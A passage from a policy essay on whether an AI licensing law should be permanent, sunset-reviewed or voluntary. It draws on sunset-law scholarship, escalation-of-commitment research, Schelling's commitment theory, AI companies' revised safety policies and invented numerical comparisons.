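Other legal scholars expect temporary laws to last. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, traces a subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew in scope and size until it was extremely hard to repeal. Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* reports Emily Berman's argument that sunsets in counterterrorism laws have entrenched excessive security measures instead of limiting them. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, disputes Gersen's central claim and argues that sunsets don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

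A vote on renewing a temporary law may have little to do with how the law has worked. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and finds that it depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would otherwise apply. If the alternative to a licensing law were no federal rules at all, these legislators might renew the law despite clear evidence of its flaws. They might also let a good law lapse because they preferred having no rules.

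Interest groups can also form before the evidence is available. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that calling a policy an experiment helps build a coalition for it, but that the policy then creates interests that make it hard to stop. Large AI companies might oppose licensing at first, spend heavily to comply, and then defend it because smaller rivals can't afford to. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees this as a recurring pattern in which laws passed out of fear of new technology protect established firms and suppress experimentation.

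An expiry date is more likely to lead to a real review if the law specifies what reviewers should find out. Gubler defines an experimental rule as one that an agency adopts, from the start, to produce information for a more permanent decision. A licensing law could require the regulator to record every refusal, delay and serious fault it finds, and pay an independent body to analyse them before Congress votes on renewal. Congress could still ignore the analysis.

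### Why people don't stop

Private organizations have trouble stopping too. In 2004 the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued that many investments firms call real options aren't options. In Tewari's summary, they hold that a real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful decision still to make.

A share option expires on a known date, and its holder normally can't do much to change the share price. By contrast, a firm with a disappointing project can keep working on it or change its purpose, for example by redesigning a product that customers don't want or looking for other customers. Managers can rarely prove that no version would succeed, so there is no obvious moment to give up.

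The licensing campaign could continue in the same way. If the bill failed, the staff could turn to the states. If voters disliked the message, they could write a new one. Either change might be sensible, and a strict rule against such changes would sometimes end a campaign that was about to succeed. Adner and Levinthal recognized that the more freely a firm can redefine a project, the more the firm may discover, but the harder the project becomes to abandon.

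People who chose a project may be especially reluctant to end it. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to choose which of a company's two divisions should get research money. Students who then learned that their division had done badly gave it an average of about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those whose division had done well gave it about $9 million. The difference was much smaller among students who had not made the first choice themselves.

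The experiment used imaginary money, and putting more into a struggling division isn't always a mistake. But Staw and colleagues later found a related pattern in Californian banks, which were more likely to recognize and write off bad loans after a change in senior managers. This suggests that someone who didn't approve the original grant should decide whether to stop a campaign.

If the funder might not use the licensing campaign's exit, the exit has to undo more harm than in the earlier calculation. Launching at once is better than waiting to learn only if the funder can expect to undo more than five eighths of the harm. If using the exit would undo 80% of the harm, the funder would have to use it in at least 78% of harmful cases. An exit that undid only 60% wouldn't be enough even if the funder always used it.

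### When a promise has to hold

An exit can also make a commitment less useful, even when the exit works perfectly. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain power over others by limiting their own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it gives its enemy more reason to believe it will fight, because it can no longer retreat. Burning the bridge would do little to convince the enemy if the army could easily rebuild it.

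How a company responds to a licensing law depends partly on how long it expects the law to last. Suppose a company can spend 20 on better security, which will save it 3 a year in reviews for as long as it needs a licence. Under a permanent law, the spending pays for itself within seven years. Under a law that expires after five years, the company saves only 15. If Congress might renew the law once, for another five years, the company should spend the money only if it thinks the chance of renewal is more than a third.

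The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* says that people need some stability to plan, and mentions an argument that some rigidity in regulation can be good. Fagan and Khan find a similar effect from delay in a model where a crisis may arrive at any time and people can prepare in ways that make a coming rule more effective. The later people expect the rule, the less they prepare, so lawmakers should act earlier than they would if nobody responded to the announcement of a rule. Acting early still has the disadvantage that lawmakers know less.

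American constitutional law doesn't let Congress pass laws that a later Congress can't repeal in the ordinary way. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that Congress should have this power. Listokin replies that legislators who think ahead will keep a useful promise even without being bound, because breaking it would damage their credibility, while short-sighted legislators are likely to undervalue flexibility and bind their successors too often.

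That reply is weaker when power changes hands, because a new majority may gain from breaking its opponents' promise while others bear the loss of trust. The case for a durable rule on dangerous AI is that the pressure to drop it will be greatest when a rival is about to release a powerful model, which is also when it is most needed.

#### Promises that companies can revise

AI companies' voluntary safety policies show how this pressure works. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to stop regardless of what its competitors do, but it does promise to publish regular risk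 reports and a list of safety goals.

Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act on safety and that it had been hard to tell when a model had become dangerous. The last reason is what one would expect from a policy that people can revise as they learn. A law fixing the 2023 version in place might have locked in poor tests. The first reason has little to do with learning, since Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors.

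OpenAI put a similar exit into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would confirm beforehand that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

A conditional promise of this kind can still influence rivals. If a company knows that others will relax their safeguards as soon as it does, it gains less by going first. But this works only if companies can see what the others are doing and would all prefer to stay careful. A company that misreads a rival's release, or thinks a short lead is worth having, could relax its own safeguards and lead the others to do the same.

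Under both policies, the company that would gain from using the exit also decides whether to use it. A licensing law would give that decision to Congress or a regulator and bind all the companies.

### Aims that small steps can't reach

Listokin contrasts this willingness to experiment with the approach of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who wanted reformers to make one small change, observe its effect and only then make the next. Burke's method assumes that part of a reform has an observable effect by itself, so it can fail when the parts work only together.

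Companies could escape one state's licensing law by moving their data centres, and might escape ten states' laws the same way. A funder with a rule to stop after any campaign that produced no safety benefit would therefore stop after the first, even if a national law would do a great deal of good. The funder could instead judge the early campaigns by other results, such as whether they won over legislators whose votes a national law would need.

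Small steps may also give opponents time to organize between steps. If the goal requires a large project, the funder can build an exit into that project instead of hoping that a series of small ones will add up to it.

### Three versions of the licensing campaign

The funder could campaign for a permanent law, a law that lapses after five years unless Congress reviews and renews it, or a voluntary code for companies.

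| Version | What people could learn | What they could undo | What others could rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | How licensing works over decades, including whether companies slowly capture the regulator | Details by amendment or agency rule; the whole law only by repeal | Companies could plan for the long term and expect the law to bind their rivals too |
| Law with a five-year review | Costs, delays, refusals and early attempts at evasion, but probably not slow capture | The law would end by default, although opponents and organizations would remain | Firm rules at first, with growing doubt as the expiry date approached |
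| Voluntary code | Which tests and reports are practical for the companies that join | Each company could leave or rewrite the code at any time | Little when competition was strongest |

The funder can also compare each exit's benefits with its drawbacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that Congress would eventually undo 10% of the harm from a bad permanent law, and that the five-year review would raise this to 50%. If the chance of harm is 40%, the permanent law is worth 31.2.

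The review avoids another 12.8 units of harm on average. But it may reduce the benefit of a good law, because companies prepare less and Congress may let the law lapse. If the review removes 10% of that benefit, the law with the review is worth 38 and is the better choice. If it removes 30%, the law is worth only 26. The law is worth the same with or without the review when the review removes about 21% of the benefit.

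A voluntary code with a fifth of the law's effects would be worth at most 12, even if companies could undo all the harm it did. But if the chance of harm were 60%, the permanent law would be worth −3.2 and the code could be worth up to 8. At that chance of harm, the law with a review would be worth 12 if the review removed a tenth of the good, and it would be better than the permanent law as long as the review removed less than 48%.

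Congress could also make only part of the law temporary. It could require licences permanently but let the computing threshold expire every few years, so that someone has to reconsider it. That would suit a funder who is fairly confident about licensing and unsure about the threshold, but not one who mainly fears regulatory capture.
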